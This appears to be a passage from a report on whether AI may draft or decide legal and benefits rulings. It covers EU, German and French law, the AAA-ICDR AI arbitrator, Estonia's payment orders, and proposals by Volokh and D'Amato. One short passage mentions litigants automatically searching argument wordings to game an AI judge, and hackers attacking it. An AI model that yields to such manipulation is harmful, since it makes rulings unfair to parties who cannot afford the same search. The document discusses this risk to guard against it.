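- detecting departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing the file

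The exemption is never available for profiling, which means automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, such as their reliability, behaviour or economic situation.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these tests to courts. A program that searches case law by keyword is outside point 8(a), as is a tool that builds a timeline from the evidence without evaluating it. A program that reads the facts and picks out the relevant precedents is high-risk. So is a system that drafts payment orders, even when nobody disputes the debt, although supporters of this view want to automate that kind of routine work.

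The Commission largely agrees with Quebec's chief judges that a program can shape a decision by selecting material. It thinks a tool that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" does more than a narrow procedural task. But it would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits official, as long as the official reviews the relevant information.

Whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends on its purpose and how much its output influences the decision, so adding a human reviewer is not enough by itself to take it out of that category. The Act is also no more lenient about facts than about law, so a system that helps a judge interpret disputed evidence can be high-risk even if it doesn't address any evaluative question.

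Recital 61 of the Act allows AI to support judges but states that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". Strikaitė-Latušinskaja concludes that the European framework firmly excludes autonomous AI judges. This fairly describes what European institutions want, but the Act is less explicit than she suggests. A recital guides how a law is interpreted and doesn't impose a duty by itself. She also reads the Act as requiring separate human verification before any decision rests solely on AI output, but its express rule on separate verification concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The general duty of human oversight would still make a fully automatic court hard to defend.

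These high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late, as the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III, including those in courts and benefits agencies.

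### Nora's case under the three laws

Suppose that each of these laws governed Nora's case and that another law authorised automation, which satisfies the first German condition. The German column uses section 35a rather than the separate welfare provision.

| Step | Section 35a (Germany) | Article 47 (France) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding her fortnightly earnings | A machine may do it alone | A machine may do it alone if the agency tells her and can explain how | Extracting figures may be exempt, but flagging her for investigation is high-risk |
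| Deciding whether she was in a couple | Not clearly reserved to a person | Needs a person if the program uses data about her sex life | High-risk |
| Calculating the debt | A machine may do it alone | A machine may do it alone, on the same terms as for earnings | Ordinary fixed-rule software probably falls outside the Act |
| Deciding whether to waive it | Needs a person | Needs a person if the program uses data about her mother's health | High-risk |
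| Reviewing the decision inside the agency | Same test as the first decision | Needs a person | High-risk |

The EU entries come from point 5(a) of Annex III, which covers systems that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits or reclaim benefits already paid. The agency isn't a court, so point 8(a) would apply only if Nora's case reached one. A tool that reads payslips could also lose its exemption if the agency connected it to others, because the European Commission assesses linked systems as a whole. If it fed a program for deciding who is in a couple, it would be part of a high-risk system.

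The three laws disagree most about whether two people are a couple. On the view that people should evaluate, an official must answer this question. The German test might let a machine answer it, because the courts can check the result in full. The French test would require a person, but only because the Australian criteria include any sexual relationship. If the Australian Parliament deleted that criterion, the French test might no longer require a person, even though the question would still call for as much evaluation. EU law would permit an AI system to assess the couple, subject to safeguards. None of the three laws requires a person to decide on the ground that the question calls for a value judgement.

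The German test protects the waiver, but an agency could avoid the test by splitting the decision in two. A machine would send Nora the demand for $2,100, and an official would consider a waiver only if she asked for one. Nora, who is behind on the rent, would then have to know that waivers exist. Services Australia requires staff to consider a waiver when they first raise a debt, which would prevent this split.

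The laws also differ on automating findings about earnings, which supporters of this view consider safe. The Commission treats a program that flags benefit applications for possible fraud as high-risk even if an official then takes over, because the flag alone can lead to delay or suspension. This is sensible, since a program that misreads Nora's payslips may leave her facing a debt she doesn't owe, even though the question was purely factual. Knowing the type of question helps to establish who has the authority to answer it, but doesn't show how often a machine will get the answer wrong.

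Dividing the work this way also gives governments a reason to replace standards with rules, since machines may apply only rules. Parliament could declare that former partners who share a home count as a couple. A program could decide Nora's status from the lease in seconds, and every claimant in her position would get the same answer. She would owe $2,100, even if she and Paul had separated as she said.

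## The view that AI may draft or decide first if a person has the last word

People who take the third view would let AI handle evaluative questions too. An AI system could assess whether Nora and Paul were a couple, and even how much of the debt to waive, as long as a person can reject its answer.

A person can have the last word in two ways. In a sign-off design, AI drafts the ruling for a person to adopt. In an appeal-only design, the AI's ruling takes effect and a person hears only the challenges. The two designs lead to different results when nobody acts. If an official never signs a draft demand for $2,100, Nora doesn't have to pay anything yet, but if the demand takes effect at once and she doesn't challenge it, she has to pay.

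### A person signs every decision

The best-known sign-off system is the AI arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association and its international arm, together known as AAA-ICDR. It opened on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided from documents alone (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025).

Suppose a roofer claims $40,000 from a building contractor for extra work, and the contractor replies that she never got the written approval their contract requires. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes what would happen next:

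1. Both sides opt in. If either refuses, the case goes to ordinary arbitration.
2. Each side submits its arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The AI summarises them, and the parties correct any mistakes.
3. The AI produces a timeline and summaries of the whole case, including the key issues. The parties can comment on these, and the arbitrator sees their comments.
4. The AI summarises the key issues again for a human arbitrator, who can edit the summaries. It then analyses the issues, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
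5. The AI drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it where necessary and issues it.

*AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that AAA-ICDR trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. Two construction lawyers writing in Law360 (2025) put the number at about 1,400. In *AI Arbitration*, Gorer (2026) worries that a system trained this way will repeat the habits of past arbitrators. If those arbitrators were strict about written approval, the roofer may lose for that reason, and her arbitrator may not learn from the draft that others would have been more lenient.

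The AI arbitrator handles only cases based on documents, which excludes those that depend on whether a witness is believable, so the strict view's argument about questioning people is weak here. The Law360 lawyers add that small construction claims can cost too much to arbitrate in the usual way. Some roofers would therefore be unlikely to get a ruling without the AI arbitrator.

AAA-ICDR reports that in its early results, cases finished 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less. It has also said that case time can fall from 60–75 days to 30–45 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with the 20–25% figure, since going from 75 days to 45 is a 40% cut. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* describes the savings as results of early testing, so they may not come from live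 disputes.

AAA-ICDR's page on the tool doesn't give the number of cases the tool has decided. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026), an article written with AI assistance, mentions a "first official case" by March 2026, which is weak evidence that the tool has been used much. The page also doesn't give the share of drafts that arbitrators changed, which would be more useful than the savings for judging whether the human review is real.

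At the launch, AAA-ICDR said it would extend the tool to other industries, other types of case and larger claims. It expects the tool to cover consumer and employment disputes eventually. But the law firm KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (30 May 2026) still described the tool as handling a narrow category of disputes without live testimony. The main addition in 2026 was a simulator, which lets one side submit its case and get a non-binding prediction of how an arbitrator might rule.

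### Whether the first draft decides the case

Gorer's main objection to this design is that arbitrators may review the AI's work instead of reaching their own view. Whoever writes the first draft chooses the order of the arguments and how much space each one gets. Automation bias could then lead the arbitrator to accept those choices too readily.

AAA-ICDR replies that the parties check the summaries, a step its representative Svetlana Gitman described in a Mayer Brown webinar. Mayer Brown notes that parties often feel an arbitrator hasn't understood their evidence or arguments. This review is an advantage over ordinary arbitration, where the roofer might not learn until the award that the arbitrator had misread her invoice.

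However, the parties never see the AI's analyses of the issues or its draft award. Suppose the summary correctly states that the contractor asked for the extra work by text message. The draft might still reject the roofer's claim because there was no written approval, when another arbitrator would have found that the contractor had waived that requirement. The roofer can't answer that reasoning because she gets to check only the summary.

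The arbitrator can edit the list of issues before the AI analyses them, which helps. Writing down a provisional view before opening the draft would help more, though it would use up some of the time saved.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls headed civil justice in England and Wales, doubts that judges in a busy court would continue to review AI decisions carefully. Legal Futures' *Vos* quotes his warning that if a judge faces 1,000 decisions, "economic and time pressures will inevitably lead to judicial approval". Spending even ten minutes on each would take 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, and ten minutes isn't long enough to read most files.

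### Why consent works for arbitrators and not for courts

Arbitration rests on the parties' agreement, so they can choose an unusual procedure. Vos (2026), in *AI in Arbitration*, thinks they could even agree to let a machine make the final decision, with no person involved. He points out that eBay settles about 60 million disputes a year within 24 hours, though he is guessing that no human decides them.

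American law is less certain. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 basically requires courts to enforce agreements and awards according to their terms. But she doubts they would enforce an award made purely by AI that no person had approved. In January 2026, the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

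Parties who agree to arbitration haven't necessarily agreed to let the arbitrator use AI. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the losing side alleged that a human arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the case. A federal court dismissed the petition in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on whether using AI this way would invalidate an award.

The parties also give up most court review, in addition to a human decider. David Horton, a law professor at UC Davis, explains that American courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds such as bias or misconduct, and generally can't examine the reasoning. He doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough. (The Quebec court that set aside an award over invented authorities was applying different law.) The arbitrator's review is therefore close to the roofer's last chance to have a mistake caught.

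A court can't get its authority from consent, because it often binds people who never agreed to be there. If a court used AI only when both sides consented, a debtor who wanted to delay could refuse. If it used AI without asking, it would need some other source of authority. Vos argues that the right to a human judge is so entrenched in Britain that only legislation could change it. Lord Briggs (2026), a UK Supreme Court justice, similarly says that the future role of AI is a matter for the people, and taxpayers in particular, not for lawyers and judges.

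Consent could become nearly as weak in arbitration. A contractor and a roofer who both opt in after a dispute arises have made a real choice. But AAA-ICDR expects to expand into consumer and employment disputes, and a customer who clicks "accept" on a phone contract with an AI arbitration clause on page 14 has made little real choice.

### A person hears only the appeals

Vos has repeatedly raised the possibility of courts in which AI decides first and human judges hear only appeals. Vos (2025), in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, gives the example of someone claiming compensation for an injury. Judges set these damages largely by comparison with earlier awards, and the claimant might prefer an AI's figure now to a similar figure from a judge in two years, especially if they could appeal to a human judge.

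A year later, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, Vos (2026) predicted that programs will decide many routine cases as reliably as judges do. Parties would have to agree at first, but he expected agreement to become automatic once they saw how much time and money the programs save. He cited a French legal think tank, Le Club des Juristes, which has recommended considering algorithms for personal injury compensation.

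Vos thinks cost will push courts towards machines whether or not that is wise. He recommends that nobody lose the right to a human decision without fully informed consent, legislation and a careful public debate, and that people keep making the final appellate decisions about basic legal rights. In June 2026 he left open whether every case should carry a final appeal to a human judge. Legal Futures' *Vos eyes machine-made decisions for property disputes* reports that he is also undecided about letting a machine decide whether people may stay in their homes.

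He wants people to make the final decision because courts are the last resort. If a government computer gets someone's pension wrong, they can go to court, but they can't appeal beyond the final court. He also worries that the law would stop developing if machines made all the decisions, since many cases have more than one defensible answer.

This argument supports allowing appeals to a human judge, but much depends on the kind of appeal. Vos himself notes that appeal courts don't overturn a ruling merely because they would have seen the facts differently. If judges showed the same deference to a machine, its factual mistakes would usually stand. To be a real check, the appeal would have to let the judge consider the evidence afresh.

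People also have to use their right of appeal. If an AI system gets 50 of 1,000 rulings wrong, and one in five of the people it wronged appeals, the courts correct ten mistakes and leave 40, even if all the appeals succeed. Those who don't appeal are likely to include people who are ill, short of money or unable to understand the decision letter. An appeal-only design needs either a very accurate system or someone to check a random sample of unchallenged rulings.

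Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights is also a legal obstacle in Europe. It guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal", and Vos thinks an AI system probably can't be one, though he sees arguments on both sides. His argument that machines lack empathy and mercy doesn't obviously concern independence, which usually means freedom from the parties and the government.

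A right of appeal to a human might not be enough to justify letting AI decide first. The European Court of Human Rights lets officials and professional bodies decide first if a court can later reconsider the whole matter. In *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), it refused to apply that reasoning to an ordinary criminal court, which had to be impartial itself. A system in which humans hear only appeals is therefore easier to defend in a benefits agency than in a trial court.

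### What Estonia built

Estonia often appears in this debate as the country with a robot judge. In March 2019, Wired reported that the justice ministry had asked the government's chief data officer to design one for small claims, and the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated the story. By November, a law review article, *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019), had described an Estonian system for claims of up to €7,000 with an appeal to a human judge.

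Three years later, in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the Wired article misleading and said there had never been such a project, or even an ambition to have one.

Estonia has a highly automated procedure for payment orders, which let creditors collect debts that the debtor doesn't seriously contest. In 2022 these orders made up about half of all civil cases. At that time, court officials ran the procedure, software generated the documents, and the ministry planned to automate the rest. IDEAL, a guide to cross-border debt enforcement, now lists three possible issuers of an order: a judge, an assistant judge or the information system itself. A contested case can move to ordinary court proceedings. This is a modest appeal-only design, in which software confirms that the legal conditions are met but doesn't weigh evidence.

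Estonian judges concluded that many lenders were breaking the rules on responsible lending, which courts are supposed to check in consumer credit cases. Even the simple payment-order procedure was a problem here, because it gave judges no way to compare a lender's claims with evidence. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that the courts agreed to stop using the procedure for such claims for the time being. Kai Härmand, a senior judge, said that "we're just creating more debtors". Luha's *Procedural statistics for district, administrative and circuit courts in 2025* reports that payment-order cases fell by 34.3% in 2025, to 31,120. The courts' decision may partly explain the fall.

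Blaming automation for the bad loans would be unfair, since a human official following the same procedure would have missed them too. But the debtors could have objected, and enough of them evidently didn't for judges to see a pattern, so a losing party's failure to object is weak evidence that a ruling is right.

Latvia is considering a similar step. In *EOPP and the Estonian Code of Civil Procedure*, Rieksta-Liepiņa (2025) told Estonian officials that Latvia planned payment orders that no judge "or any other person" would make, and asked whether Estonia's system had ever generated a wrong order. Estonia's next step is to have AI write drafts that a person approves. Lauri's *Towards fully digital courts with AI* lists "initial judgment drafts" among the tasks the ministry wants AI to take on.

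### The agentic referee

Karin Schwartz's plan for AI to rule on requests for evidence, which she calls the "agentic referee", combines elements of the sign-off and appeal-only designs. In her former department, parties waited more than four months for the first available hearing date.

In Schwartz's plan, if both sides consented, an AI system vetted by the court would get the same papers as the judge, use only the facts in them, and go through the requests one by one. Both sides would then receive the AI's full proposal and could object to any part of it. The judge would decide the disputed parts afresh. If a motion covered 200 requests, she might have to decide only the six that drew objections.

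This largely answers the objection about first drafts. Unlike the roofer, the parties would see the AI's reasoning and could challenge it before it bound them. They would also have a strong incentive to find mistakes that hurt them. The judge might still anchor on the AI's answer when she decided the six objections, but she would also have a lawyer's argument against it.

The other 194 requests are harder to defend. Schwartz says a judge would keep ultimate responsibility for every decision, yet under her proposal no judge would need to examine a ruling that neither side challenged. Under California's rules, courts must require judges to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI-generated material they use. Schwartz argues that vetting the system, letting both sides check its work and ruling on their objections could together count as reasonable steps. If the rules instead require the judge to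 verify the AI's whole proposal first, the judge would in effect have to decide the motion before the AI could help.

The state's code of judicial ethics also forbids judges from abandoning their personal responsibility to decide. Schwartz replies that California law already lets parties send a dispute to a human referee, whose powers can exceed those she would give to AI.

Her argument is persuasive when both sides are companies with good lawyers, because the lawyers would check what the judge doesn't. She therefore excludes cases in which one side has no lawyer or is badly outmatched. That leaves out most people in Nora's position, so a court that wanted to use AI in their cases would have to pay someone else to look for mistakes.

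## The view that AI should decide where it judges better

The most permissive view, that a machine's ruling may be final wherever the machine judges better than people, is much older than LLMs. In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, D'Amato (1977) asked what a legal system would gain and lose if computers made its rulings. He was a law professor interested in whether law can govern a case regardless of the judge's inclinations. He assumed that existing law could settle every dispute and that the computer would always rule the same way on the same facts.

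People would still find those facts and type them into the computer, which would measure which side's past wins the case most resembled and return a score. A score near 1 would mean that the law was almost entirely on the plaintiff's side, a score near zero that the precedents were divided, and a negative score that the defendant won. Lawyers would build the program much as developers build a risk score, using thousands of past cases and coding perhaps fifty facts per case along with who won.

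D'Amato would have started with disputes about procedure, such as which court can hear a case or which state's law applies. Litigants with weak cases drag these disputes out to wear down the other side, and he thought most people would rather have a quick, cheap answer than a perfect one. He considered criminal trials the worst place to start, partly because a computer could never acquit someone in defiance of the law, as juries sometimes do.

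### Judging the opinion rather than the judge

That computer could produce only a number. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) imagines one that writes full opinions. He argues that courts should accept it as a judge if its opinions are good enough, regardless of how it produces them.

He proposes a contest in which an AI system and, say, ten average judges each write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of ten experts, perhaps retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The AI passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average judge's do. It doesn't have to beat the best judges, because courts can't put one of them in every courtroom.

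Volokh uses "persuade" to mean that the experts end up believing the result is right, not just that they admire the argument. He chose this measure because lawyers disagree about what makes a ruling correct, but each expert can say whether an opinion convinced them. The panel can also test for other qualities, such as compassion. He thinks people need compassionate judgments rather than compassionate judges, so a machine wouldn't have to feel compassion. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) quotes him asking why anyone should prefer "judges who are proven to produce a worse work product".

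Finding facts needs a different test, because a persuasive account can be false. The contestants would watch recorded testimony from cases where the organisers know the truth, for instance because conclusive evidence turned up later.

Persuasiveness is also an unreliable measure of legal correctness, since a gifted writer can make a wrong result convincing. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting skilled advocates. Their experience helps, but developers commonly train LLMs to give answers that people rate highly, which is close to training them to pass this test. Ten cases are also far too few. If a system makes a disastrous mistake in one case in a hundred, a ten-case test has about a 90% chance of missing it. The panel would need about 300 cases for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

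### Why the ruling would be final

Passing the test might justify only letting AI draft rulings. Volokh goes further by comparing the system to a junior lawyer. Her firm checks every draft until it trusts her, then makes her a partner and stops checking. If judges almost never need to change an AI's drafts, a court could likewise promote it from assistant to judge. (He accepts that in America this would generally require changing the constitution.)

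Human review can also make a good system worse. Suppose a system gets 95 of 100 cases right, and a judge who reviews them all changes seven rulings. If two of those changes correct mistakes and five introduce new ones, only 92 rulings are right. The judge might make the new mistakes because of a liking for one of the lawyers or sympathy for one of the parties. Volokh considers freedom from such prejudices the main advantage of an AI judge over a human judge who uses AI.

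This argument depends on how many mistakes the judge corrects for each one the judge introduces. If the judge corrected four and introduced one, the review would be worth having. A court could measure this ratio only if it could tell which rulings were right.

### A right to a better decision

EU data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, looks for a principle that could justify a general right of this kind and finds none. Accuracy doesn't support it, because machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. He also doubts that people have a strong interest in taking part personally, since they usually act through lawyers.

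Dignity might even be a reason to prefer the machine. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* quotes Huq's observation that it can be humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine your flaws. Nora, for example, might well prefer to tell a computer about her sleeping arrangements.

Huq tentatively suggests that people may have a better claim to a "well-calibrated machine decision" than to a human one. Besides estimating probabilities accurately, the system must not rely on flawed data, must meet the standards of its industry, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. If it falls short, the usual remedy would be a better system rather than a decision by a human official.

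He doesn't fully support the permissive view, because he excludes decisions with an ethical or normative component, and he thinks many of the questions courts decide have one. So a machine might settle Nora's earnings but not the waiver. He was writing about predictive systems, before LLMs could argue for or against a waiver. They can now, but not necessarily well. Cary Coglianese, who reviewed the article for The Regulatory Review, goes further and expects that people may one day demand a right to machine decisions.

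Someone can reject the right to a human decision without wanting machines to have final authority. Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes in *The Right to a Human Decision* that the right has failed on all counts, but wants the law to find other ways to strengthen human agency.

### How consistent human judges are

Much of the argument for AI rests on how erratic human judges can be. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 22,361 bail cases from 2020 to 2025 in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. After a hearing, magistrates released the defendant on a personal bond, which requires no money up front, in 17.5% of cases and set bail in the rest.

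The researchers tested whether a few simple rules could predict the decisions of each of 21 magistrates. They used decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has more than one prior warrant. For each magistrate, they found all the small trees that predicted about as well as the best one. About 18% of decisions didn't fit any of these trees. They read the records of 100 such cases and traced every mismatch to errors on forms, events outside the county, or details the magistrate knew but the data didn't include.

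They then removed the decisions that didn't fit and built one tree per magistrate from the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. This overstates the trees' accuracy, because the researchers had already removed the decisions that trees couldn't predict. If those count as failures, a tree that matches 85% of the remaining decisions matches only about 70% of the total.

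The magistrates also seemed to follow different rules. For defendants aged 24 or under, the trees for two of the magistrates gave opposite answers 94% of the time. In actual decisions on similar cases, the same magistrate ruled the same way 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time.

Similar cases aren't identical, and a magistrate may have had a good reason, such as the level of violence, to treat two assaults differently. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5% of personal bonds at random would agree about 71% of the time, so the 55% figure must partly reflect which cases and magistrates the researchers compared. The gap between 76% and 55% is more informative than either number, and suggests that a defendant's freedom depended partly on who was on duty.

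A single program would end that lottery, though it could do so by being equally harsh to everyone. Manchanda and colleagues want to keep human judges because defendants need a person to turn to when the data is wrong or their circumstances are unusual. The 100 cases they read are good evidence for this, since a program that saw only the court's data would have missed what the magistrates knew.

### The New York bail study

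Before LLMs, the best-known evidence that a machine could outperform judges was *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a New York City study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained an algorithm on past cases to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, quotes their main estimates, in which "crime" chiefly meant missing a court date. With the same number of people in jail, the algorithm could cut crime by 14.4% to 24.7%, or it could jail 18.5% to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

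The central problem is that nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Suppose judges release 70 of 100 defendants and jail 30, and the algorithm would jail ten of the 70 and release ten of the 30. Court records show how many of the ten released defendants missed court, but not how many of the ten jailed ones would have. A judge may have jailed a man with a clean record because he said at the hearing that he was about to leave the state. If researchers assume he would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, they make the algorithm look better than it is.

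Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones who had received a similar mix of cases. They started with the people whom the lenient judges had released and had the algorithm choose more of them to jail, until as many were jailed as under the strict judges. They knew the outcomes for everyone still free. But this method couldn't show what would have happened if the algorithm had released people whom even lenient judges jailed.

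### What the view still has to show

Researchers can count missed court dates, but no later event will reveal whether Nora and Paul were legally a couple. Anyone who wants a machine's ruling on that question to be final first needs a way to measure whether the ruling is correct.

Hasday suggests three ways to show that a machine is more accurate than human judges. The simplest is for everyone concerned to agree that it is, as they do about baseball's robot umpire, since human umpires get about 8% of ball and strike calls wrong. Another is to check whether the machine matches the rulings of human appeal judges more often than lower judges do. The third relies on the Condorcet jury theorem. If each judge is independently right 70% of the time, a majority of 11 judges is right about 92% of the time. A machine that reliably predicted how most qualified judges would rule could therefore be more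 accurate than a typical judge.

Any of these methods would be hard to use in Nora's case. Lawyers are unlikely to agree on what "couple" means. Only some losing parties appeal, so appeal rulings are incomplete in much the same way as bail records. And if most judges share a prejudice about former partners who live together, their mistakes aren't independent and a majority may be no more accurate than one judge.

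A machine's ruling also has to stay the same when someone rewords the file without changing the facts. An LLM might respond differently to "we were together for Christmas" and "I had Christmas lunch at his mother's, and he was there". Developers can largely remove chance, so that the same text gets the same answer, but different wordings could still get different answers. A court could test for this by rewording each file 100 times and running every version. If Nora won in 55 versions and lost in 45, the machine clearly shouldn't make the final decision.

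Volokh proposes a related test for prejudice, changing only a witness's race or sex to see whether the ruling changes. Machines have the advantage of being testable this way, since a human judge would remember the first version.

The parties will look for weaknesses too. Volokh worries that a litigant could run thousands of versions of an argument through the program and submit the one that works best. In Posner and Saran's experiments, an LLM followed precedent regardless of sympathy, so appeals to pity may not help much, but an automated search could find phrases that no lawyer would think of. Publishing the program would let outsiders check it for bias, but it would also make such a search easier. A company could afford to run one, while Nora would probably just send a letter. Hackers would also have a strong incentive to attack the program, because it might decide most of the cases in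 a country.

Finally, the law needs a way to change. D'Amato admitted that his computer would freeze the precedents. He proposed that a higher court review every case with a score between −0.05 and 0.05, and that the legislature reprogram the computer by passing new laws.

One of D'Amato's own examples shows why reviewing only close cases isn't enough. In 1965, Wisconsin's Supreme Court overruled a long line of precedents that applied the law of the place where an accident happened. A passenger hurt in Nebraska could then rely on the more generous law of Wisconsin, where everyone involved lived. With so many precedents against the passenger, the computer would presumably not have scored the case as close, and no judge would have reviewed it. D'Amato would add a second score for public policy, which a court could use to overrule the first, but then the computer's answer would no longer be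 final.

Volokh would instead repeat his contest about every three years, so the experts could choose a system that reflected newer values. That should work for gradual changes in opinion, but it does little for the person whose case first shows that the law is unjust, because that person will have lost before the next contest.

### One error in every case

Defenders of the strict view worry that one flaw in a shared system could affect thousands of rulings, even if the system made fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose officials decide 100,000 benefit cases and get 5% of them wrong. Their 5,000 mistakes are scattered among all kinds of people. A single model that gets 2% wrong makes only 2,000 mistakes, but all of them might concern people who, like Nora, still live with a former partner, and those people would lose every time. Human judges share some prejudices too, but rarely to the same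 extent.

Supporters reply that someone can find such an error and correct it once. Manchanda and colleagues argue that algorithms are easier to fix than judges, because researchers can test them on huge numbers of cases, while appeal courts usually defer to the judge below. An agency that discovered the mistake about former partners could correct the model, rerun all 100,000 cases and repay everyone affected more quickly than it could change the habits of thousands of officials.

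This is a good reply if somebody notices the error. When officials disagree, lawyers can spot the problem from their conflicting rulings, but a model that always makes the same mistake produces no conflict. The error may also be hard to correct. Manchanda and colleagues have simple formulas in mind, in which an engineer can see the faulty step and change it. But retraining an LLM to handle former partners correctly might change its answers in other cases, so the agency would have to retest it.

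Volokh suggests having several differently designed programs decide the facts, and requiring all or most of them to agree. That would catch a mistake that only one program makes, but it would be less effective against shared mistakes, which are likely if the developers used the same training data.

The reply is also hard to reconcile with final rulings. Correcting the model helps the next claimant, but Nora still owes $2,100 unless the law lets someone reopen her case. Someone must also have the authority to declare that the model was wrong. If that is a person, people keep final authority over the system, even though they have given it up in individual cases.

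## Whether factual questions can be separated from evaluative ones

A government that wants machines to find facts and people to make value judgements must be able to tell the two apart. The German and French statutes on automated decisions draw similar distinctions, though neither draws exactly this one. Critics say facts and value judgements can't be separated, because values affect what decision-makers call the facts, which facts they look for and how much proof they demand. The critics are right about all three, but a machine might still be able to find facts if people can make those value judgements before it starts.

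### Questions of fact, law and both

Lawyers have their own version of the distinction. A question of fact concerns "who did what, when or where, how or why", in the words of the US Supreme Court (quoted in Steinman 2024, *Law, Fact, and Appellate Review*). A question of law concerns the legal test, such as what "living separately and apart" means. A mixed question is whether the facts satisfy the test, such as whether Nora and Paul were a couple.

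Whether a question is labelled as fact or law matters most on appeal. Appeal judges decide questions of law for themselves, but they mostly accept the trial judge's findings of fact. In *Christo Gift and another v Dr Keith Rowley* (2025), a landowner in Trinidad and Tobago had agreed to sell part of his estate, and the trial judge had to decide whether he had accepted a survey of 56.5 acres or asked for a new one, which eventually came to 85.6. She believed two witnesses who said he had asked for a new survey, although lawyers' letters from 1980 and 1981 never mentioned it. The country's Court of Appeal trusted the letters and reversed her. The Privy Council, the country's final court of appeal, restored her findings. An appeal court may overturn a finding of fact only if no reasonable judge could have made it, however sure the appeal judges are that they would have decided differently.

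One reason for this deference is that the trial judge saw and heard the witnesses. Another is that the judge knows all of the evidence. Lord Justice Lewison wrote in *Fage UK Ltd and Another v Chobani UK Ltd and Another* (2014) that a trial judge considers "the whole of the sea of evidence", while an appeal court "will only be island hopping". Neither reason depends on factual questions being free of values. The first doesn't support deferring to a machine that has read only the file, since appeal judges can read the same file. The second might, if the machine had read everything and the judges hadn't, but judges who deferred for that reason would do little to check the machine's findings.

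Appeal courts also defer on questions that aren't purely factual. The UK Supreme Court case *Iconix Luxembourg Holdings SARL v Dream Pairs Europe Inc and another* (2025) was about whether a logo on Dream Pairs shoes was confusingly similar to Umbro's. The trial judge found "a very low degree of similarity". The Court of Appeal, imagining someone looking down at another person's football boots, found "a moderately high level". The Supreme Court restored the trial judge's answer because reasonable people could differ and he had made no identifiable mistake.

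Comparing two logos takes a judgement of degree and has little to do with what is good or fair, although British judges call this kind of decision "evaluative". A question can be impossible to answer by a fixed rule and still not depend on anyone's values. People who want to reserve value judgements for humans therefore need a separate argument for reserving questions that are merely hard.

American courts have struggled to apply the labels. According to *Not Shaken Not Stirred* (2026), the US Supreme Court admitted in 1982 that it had been inconsistent about how closely to review rulings on mixed questions. In immigration cases, courts can treat a mixed question as a "question of law" when deciding whether they may hear the case, and still give the ruling on it the deference due to a finding of fact.

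Pardo and Allen conclude in *The Myth of the Law–Fact Distinction* (2003) that there is no analytical difference between questions of law and questions of fact. In their view, courts use the labels to allocate the power to decide, for practical reasons such as dividing work between judge and jury. Steinman would rely less on the labels. Appeal courts could state general principles freely, but they would need a special reason to reverse the trial court on questions those principles didn't settle.

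If Pardo and Allen are right, a government can't justify giving a question to a machine just by pointing out that courts call it factual. Courts leave such questions to trial judges and juries largely because they are well placed to answer them, so someone would have to show that the machine is well placed too.

### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Values most obviously affect how judges characterise facts. Someone who calls a punishment "cruel" reports that it caused suffering and also condemns it. Philosophers call ideas like cruelty "thick concepts".

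The amount of suffering an act causes doesn't settle whether it is cruel. A painful operation usually isn't cruel, while a brief humiliation can be. To know which features of an act count, and how much, the decider already needs some sense of what is wrong with cruelty. The work therefore can't be split so that a machine measures the suffering and a person decides whether to condemn it.

The word "reasonable" raises the same problem. Linna and Linna explain that legislators deliberately choose terms such as "reasonable", "fair" and "unconscionable" so that courts can decide case by case. They argue that applying these terms takes an understanding of social norms, ethics and common sense, and that nobody can break the terms down into well-defined factors. An LLM is trained on many examples of people using such words, so it may be good at predicting what most people would call reasonable. That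 prediction is a factual claim about other people's values, and it doesn't settle whether a court should adopt them.

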